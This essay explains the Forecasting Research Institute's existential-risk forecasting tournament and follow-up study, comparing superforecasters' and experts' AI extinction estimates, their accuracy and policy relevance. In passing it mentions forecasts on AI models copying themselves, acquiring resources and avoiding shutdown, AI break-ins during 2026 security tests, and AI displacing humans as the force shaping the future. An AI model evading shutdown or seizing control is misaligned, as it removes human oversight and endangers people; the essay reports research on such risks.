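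The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on questions about political and economic events less than two years away. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible threats. Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and specialists, and typically spent dozens of hours on the project. Later, the superforecasters and specialists debated one another.

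The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also awarded prizes for persuasive written explanations.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

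| Harm caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

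On the teams, those who argued for low estimates pointed to the poor historical record of forecasts about advanced AI, while those who argued for high ones replied that recent progress had been faster than people predicted.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only some of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from about 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

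The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One reader suspected that the experts who volunteered for such an odd project were unusually open to strange conclusions. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

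The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this, but nobody had tested whether they were.

### Why so few people changed their minds

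Few participants, even among the most active, changed their views during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because decades would pass before any result could embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

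Participants gave the institute a simpler explanation. They had argued with mostly anonymous teammates through written comments, and replies came so slowly that some lost interest while waiting.

Reciprocal scoring did not show who was right either. People who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at only 0.24%, but that group had just five members. The superforecasters also scored better because they were predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been debating for years.

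### The follow-up

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

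The institute paid participants by the hour for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for a question that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

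In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments about as well as that group could itself, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation.

### Near-term facts and older beliefs

Rosenberg and colleagues then tested whether the two groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They collected about 250 ideas for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and asked for forecasts on the best of them. One of the strongest questions was whether the AI evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

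Learning whether evaluators find these abilities would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. One person in that pair put the risk at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, and they could expect to end up about 21.5 points apart instead of 22.7. Most of the narrowing would come if evaluators did not find the abilities, because the concerned participants would then lower their estimates a little. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators did find them, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

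The 5% is for a single question, and nobody asked how people would react to several surprises together, so it would be a mistake to attribute the other 95% of the gap to beliefs about history. A skeptic's low estimate also limits how much they can expect to change it. A person's possible future estimates have to average out at the present one, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%.

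Rosenberg and colleagues describe the role of history qualitatively and do not estimate how much of the gap it explains. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They also thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence, and they distrusted theoretical arguments that no real case had confirmed. One skeptic cited the year 2000 computer bug as a doom story with little bearing on reality. This is a weak example because repairs probably prevented part of the harm.

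The concerned participants also used history, pointing out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. They asked why people should expect better treatment from something more intelligent than they are. They thought many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. So the two groups mostly disagreed about which past cases resemble AI.

The skeptics' belief in slow change shows most clearly in the forecasts for the next thousand years. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The medians for the whole period were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. For the years before 2100, however, the concerned group gave a 35% chance and the skeptics only 7.6%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely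 that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

The skeptics expected such a long delay because robots might lag behind software, some important tasks might still need people, and governments might restrict powerful systems or find them too expensive to use widely. These are claims about AI as well as history, and new evidence could lead the skeptics to revise them. They also said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The break-ins by AI models during security tests in 2026 are evidence of roughly that kind, though they fall well short of a model that copies itself and resists shutdown.

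Each side also discounted the other's experts. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

### Did leaning on history make people more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

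| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

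Both groups underestimated AI progress, the subject on which they disagreed most about the future. The superforecasters underestimated it by more, despite their better general record. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The four results provide less evidence than they seem to, because most of them came from improvements in the same language models.

Expecting slow change worked better for climate technology. Superforecasters thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts' forecasts were again less accurate.

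Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that use only past data, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

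This is the best evidence here in favour of using history, though the questions suited it, since many asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. It also separates extending a steep trend from assuming that the world will stay much as it is, which people tend to confuse. Both rely equally on the past, but they give very different forecasts for AI. The comparison between superforecasters and experts is a poorer test, because both groups used the past and they differed in many other ways, including how well they knew the technology.

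Forecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress do not show who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

The mistake matters to the superforecasters' own reasoning, because they had said their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would more than quadruple if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Anyone who shared their view in 2022 and now thinks such AI is much more likely by then should raise their estimate, though based on the superforecasters' answers it would still be only about 1%.

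These estimates are also old. The tournament's participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Karger and colleagues' paper and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), a journal article that grew out of the follow-up, both came out in 2025, but the debates behind them took place in 2022 and 2023. People who quote 0.38% or 3% as forecasters' current views are therefore quoting views formed before most of the recent progress. It isn't clear whether new estimates would be higher or lower. Faster progress might raise them, while a stronger response from governments might lower them, as it did for some of the concerned group in 2023.

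The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Whether these numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no suitable reference class and no accepted theory for calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are personal judgements that look more precise than they are, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification.

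A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction. In the tournament, one group's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the other's was one in 5,000. If 2030 passes safely, both estimates will look equally accurate.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends the exercise in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He accepts that both groups may be wrong, but he thinks policy debates on such a complicated subject are harder without shared figures, because people need a starting point from which to say that they are more or less worried, and why. The follow-up supports him, because without numbers and dates it would have been hard to discover that the two sides differed much less about the next thousand years than about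 this century.

Karger's reply is a better reason to collect the estimates than to use them in calculations, but people do use them that way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger of engineered diseases. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for that danger, though it warns that they may be wrong.

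How much this matters depends on the decision. One skeptic in the follow-up said that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. But a safeguard that is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction by 2100 exceeds 1% would be worthwhile according to the AI experts' median forecast but not the superforecasters'. The two groups' records so far do not show which median a government should use.
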